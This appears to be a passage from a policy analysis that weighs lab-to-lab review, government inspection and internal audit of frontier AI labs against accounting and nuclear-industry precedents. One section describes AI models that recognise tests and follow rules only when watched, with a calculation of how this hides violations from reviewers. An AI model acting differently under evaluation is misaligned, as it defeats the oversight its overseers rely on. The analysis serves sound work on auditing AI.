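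| Competitors gave harsher reviews | Some support for lab-to-lab review | Some support for AI auditors reviewing their competitors |
| Auditors worked longer after inspectors faulted them | A lab's safety staff might do more testing | AI auditors might do more testing, which helps only if labs act on the results |
| Many weak firms left before inspections began | Some developers might stop building frontier models | Labs might have even fewer auditors to choose from |

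The accounting record contains no evidence about how rival labs would perform as reviewers, because companies do not audit their competitors. It also contains none about government inspection of labs. The accounting equivalent would be government officials auditing every public company, which the United States has never done.

The PCAOB also left part of the original problem in place, since public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Inspection gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients but doesn't remove that pressure. A government that copied the PCAOB exactly would inspect AI auditors but still let each lab hire the one it preferred.

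A lab's incentives are more like those of an audited company, but its current practice is closer to an audit firm's, because labs do much of their own safety testing and few outside auditors are ready to take it over. The evidence about choosing reviewers and withholding files applies either way, because a firm that can do those things has the same temptation to influence the result whether the reviewer is examining audits, models or other auditors' reports.

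### Unsettled standards

A PCAOB inspector who faults an audit can point to a written rule about the evidence an auditor needs. Auditors still complain that many findings are differences of judgment. Reviewers of AI safety would face more of these disputes, because there is no agreement on how much testing is enough or what a passing score means.

The lack of rules makes expertise more valuable, because a reviewer without a rulebook has to recognise a weak test from experience. An engineer from another lab may be the best person to do that. The lack of rules also makes leniency easier to hide, because nobody can show that a generous verdict broke a rule. Stein and colleagues measured the uncertainty of an industry's risks partly by the share of its international standards still under development. They argue that when uncertainty is high, an auditor's independence, competence and access matter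 more than low cost. An AI reviewer therefore needs to be both more expert and more independent than an accounting reviewer, which weakens the case for lab-to-lab review and for an inspectorate without good engineers.

The problem is smaller when the reviewer examines a lab's practices. An inspector can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised in its own safety framework, whether it ran them before release, and who saw the results, without first settling what a safe model is. Accounting's peer reviewers similarly checked whether a firm followed its own quality control policies. But a lab with an undemanding framework could easily comply.

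### A handful of direct rivals

Accounting's peer review scheme had about 1,300 member firms, while an industry body for frontier AI might have a dozen.

Suppose a neutral body assigned each lab's reviewer at random every year. With twelve labs, a lab that received a harsh review would have a one in 11 chance of reviewing its critic the next year. Over five years, the chance of doing so at least once would be:

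1 − (10/11)⁵ ≈ 0.38

With 1,300 firms, the same calculation gives about 0.4 percent. A reviewer that expects to be reviewed later by the lab it is reviewing has a reason to be lenient. Barring labs from reviewing a lab that recently reviewed them would help, but it would leave even fewer possible reviewers, after cross-ownership and lawsuits have already ruled some out.

Competition could have the opposite effect, as it did among nearby audit firms, but the accounting evidence does not cover a case where every possible reviewer is a direct rival that will soon be reviewed itself.

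The small number of AI labs would mostly make inspection easier. The PCAOB can inspect only a sample of most firms' audits, whereas an AI inspectorate could visit every large lab and examine every major release. But inspectors' careers would be a bigger problem than in accounting, because an inspector who offended two or three labs might lose a large share of potential future employers.

### Rare disasters

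Accounting errors are common enough to count, so a lenient reviewer has some chance of being found out.

The worst AI accidents may be so rare that a good safety record proves little. Suppose each of twelve labs has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a better system of review would halve that chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 55 percent (0.99⁶⁰) under the worse system and about 74 percent (0.995⁶⁰) under the better one. That record would be only about 1.35 times as likely under the better system, so it would hardly help show which system was in place.

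Companies also have weaker reasons to prevent rare accidents than to fix frequent errors. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition pushes labs to fix such errors, including invented facts, because they annoy customers. Preventing an improbable catastrophe brings no such reward, and a lab racing for market share may delay that work. Trout adds that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest probably also underestimates their dangers the most.

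A reviewer from a rival lab may share that optimism. Engineers who think a certain kind of accident is unlikely at their own company will probably not look hard for it elsewhere. This is an argument for including people from outside the industry, though government inspectors could also neglect a kind of accident that has never happened. Either kind of reviewer would learn more by studying near misses, such as the break-ins of 2026, than by waiting for a disaster.

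The accounting studies are also limited as evidence about catastrophic risk. They mostly show changes in average audit quality, and a lab could improve the average quality of its safety work without reducing its chance of a catastrophe.

### Models that change within months

A set of accounts describes a year that has ended, so an inspector who opens the audit file a year later is looking at the same accounts the auditor saw. But AI models and the software around them keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

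Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual inspection would cover about three releases, and a review every three years would cover about ten. If reports took as long as the PCAOB's early ones, two newer models would have replaced the one under review by the time its report appeared.

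More frequent visits seem to have helped in accounting, and the argument for them is much stronger in AI. But a lab's practices change more slowly than its models. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about security and monitoring last longer, and those about who can stop a release last longest. A yearly inspection in the PCAOB's style could therefore work reasonably well for reviewing how a lab makes decisions, but model tests would have to be repeated with each release.

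Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. This favours reviewers who are always available, because engineers on loan from a rival have their own products to finish, and a visiting inspector may have left before an important change.

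### Models that recognise tests

Audit teams work harder when they can predict an inspection, but the accounts do not change when an inspector reads them. An AI model, by contrast, may follow its rules during a test and break them afterwards if it can distinguish the test from ordinary use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of tasks when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the reviewer will observe this rate of violations:

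(1 − 0.80) × 2% = 0.4%

The reviewer would report a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would not correct the error, because they would have the same bias.

How often models recognise tests is hard to measure, and it varies with the model and the realism of the test. A count of the times a model mentions being tested can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. The count can also be too high, because a model may write that it is being tested when it isn't. Claude wrote that it was in a simulation during the real break-ins of 2026, though those cases don't show how often this happens.

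Researchers could estimate how often a model recognises tests by asking it to sort a mixture of tests and records of real use. They would need to count its false alarms, since a model that called everything a test would also label every real test correctly. They would also have to check whether the model behaves differently in the cases it labels as tests, because recognition matters to a reviewer only if it changes the result.

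This problem affects tests by rival labs and government inspectors equally. It makes records of what a model did in real use more valuable. Those records contain customers' private information and commercial secrets, so a lab is unlikely to hand them to a competitor. An inspector with legal powers could demand them, so the difficulty of testing strengthens the case for inspection, if the inspector knows how to search the records.

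### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known defence of peer review comes from the nuclear industry. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect one another's plants.

Its standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each utility had a reason to care how the others were run. Before the accident, according to Rees, officials described each utility as an "island unto itself".

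The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Its account, in *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were on loan for that inspection alone and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and a week or two writing its report.

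INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. The public did not see the grades, but once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

INPO is a closer precedent for lab-to-lab review than accounting's peer review, because it inspected the organisations that ran the reactors, while accounting's peer reviewers were auditors checking other auditors. INPO also combined features that accounting kept separate. Many of its inspectors were practising engineers from other utilities, but they worked in teams with INPO's permanent staff, and the institute matched industry salaries. An industry body for AI could use the same arrangement without letting labs pick their reviewers.

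### The regulator and the insurer behind INPO

INPO relied on more than embarrassment. Nuclear utilities insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they jointly owned. The insurer required them to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight, and it charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, conducted its own inspections and could shut a plant.

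INPO needed that help at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent critical letters, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to close. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO caused dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

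In this case, INPO's inspectors had the expertise to find the problem, but peer pressure was not enough to remove the utility's leaders, who stayed for more than three years after the first warnings and left only after the regulator had acted. Trout also reports Gunningham and Rees's later argument that the industry's own system needs the threat of more regulation to keep working.

The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to make plants safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, and one measure of radiation accidents fell by a factor of six. But every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there was no unreviewed group to compare them with, and government rules also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

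The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted "intrusive" government inspections of its management after Three Mile Island, and how the NRC in the mid-1980s deferred to INPO's initiatives instead. A successful industry body can therefore weaken the case for public inspection of the practices that outsiders find hardest to see.

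The chemical industry tried something similar, with less success, when it launched a programme called Responsible Care after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports Andrew King's finding that an accident at one company did much less damage to other companies' share prices after the programme began. But King also found that the programme neither attracted more responsible firms nor led its members to improve. It seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making the industry safer.

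### Which of INPO's conditions labs share

James Ellis, a former president of INPO, gave a talk in 2015 on why INPO's success was hard to repeat elsewhere. The slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, credit a shared crisis, a strong leader in Bill Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. The slides also list advantages that other industries lacked. Utilities served different regions and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect from one another.

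| What helped INPO | Do American AI labs share it? |
|---|---|
| A common reputation | Largely, since a disaster at one lab would probably hurt the others |
| An accident that frightened every member | Not on the scale of Three Mile Island |
| A regulator that could shut a plant | No, although the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models |
| An insurer that expected membership | No |
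| Little competition between members | No |
| Nearly identical technology | Partly, since the labs build similar kinds of model but keep their methods secret |
| No trade secrets | No |
| Expert staff on industry salaries | Not yet, but the labs could afford them |

Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about voluntary safety bodies. Their 2025 paper, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concludes that such bodies can serve an important function in AI. This conclusion is compatible with Ellis's list if the body shares good methods and incident reports. It is harder to believe if the body has to inspect its members, because an inspector needs to see what competing labs most want to hide.

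Trout thinks the government could create some of the missing conditions by requiring labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they would own together. The insurer would become the centre of the industry's self-regulation. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in the idea, but nuclear history gives it some support. From 1975 American law made every nuclear operator share the cost of a major accident, but they had to pay only after one happened. According to Trout, the operators did not set up an effective self-regulatory body until Three Mile Island had happened and they were paying premiums in advance.

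But insurance alone is not enough. The owners of Three Mile Island had liability cover from a conventional insurer when the accident happened. Even in a mutual, the labs would still be competitors with secrets, and they would elect the board meant to discipline them.

INPO's record is good evidence that people from the same industry can be tough inspectors when a regulator and an insurer back them. It gives little support for voluntary testing between two labs when either can withdraw.

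### Internal audit at the labs

A lab can also set up a permanent internal audit team, which examines how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it reviews. Such teams are standard at listed companies and banks, but none of the leading AI labs seemed to have one when Schuett (2023) argued for them in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

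Gomez and colleagues describe three things a lab could have auditors examine: the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's decisions about release. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Auditing decisions is cheaper and causes less delay, and ordinary auditors already know how to do it.

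The lab would also have to decide who does the work. Its own employees pose the smallest security risk but are the least independent. An outside firm is more independent, but the lab would have to show it sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the lab brings in outside specialists and decides how much each needs to see. Some reviews could be annual, while others would run continuously or follow an incident.

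Internal auditors could fill several of the gaps left by visiting reviewers. They would be at the lab when a model changed, and they could examine models used only internally, which outside evaluators seldom cover. They could also have asked, before the summer of 2026, whether anyone was reading the records of Anthropic's security tests. Signatories to the White House accord have committed to having an internal checking team and a board committee that receives the team's reports, and internal audit would be a natural way to meet that commitment.

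The main doubt is whether employees can stand up to the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, looked at OpenAI's safety advisory group, which at the time decided which warnings to pass to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, and they had no protection against removal, so the board depended for its information on a group that the chief executive controlled. Caputo suggests that the board should approve appointments, that members should be protected from dismissal, and that the lab should set aside money for their work in advance. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary with these changes.

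The accounting record supports that caution, since the people at KPMG who obtained the PCAOB's inspection lists worked in the office responsible for the firm's quality control. An outside inspector of AI labs should therefore examine the internal auditors' work, ask which of their warnings managers overruled, and interview them without managers present.
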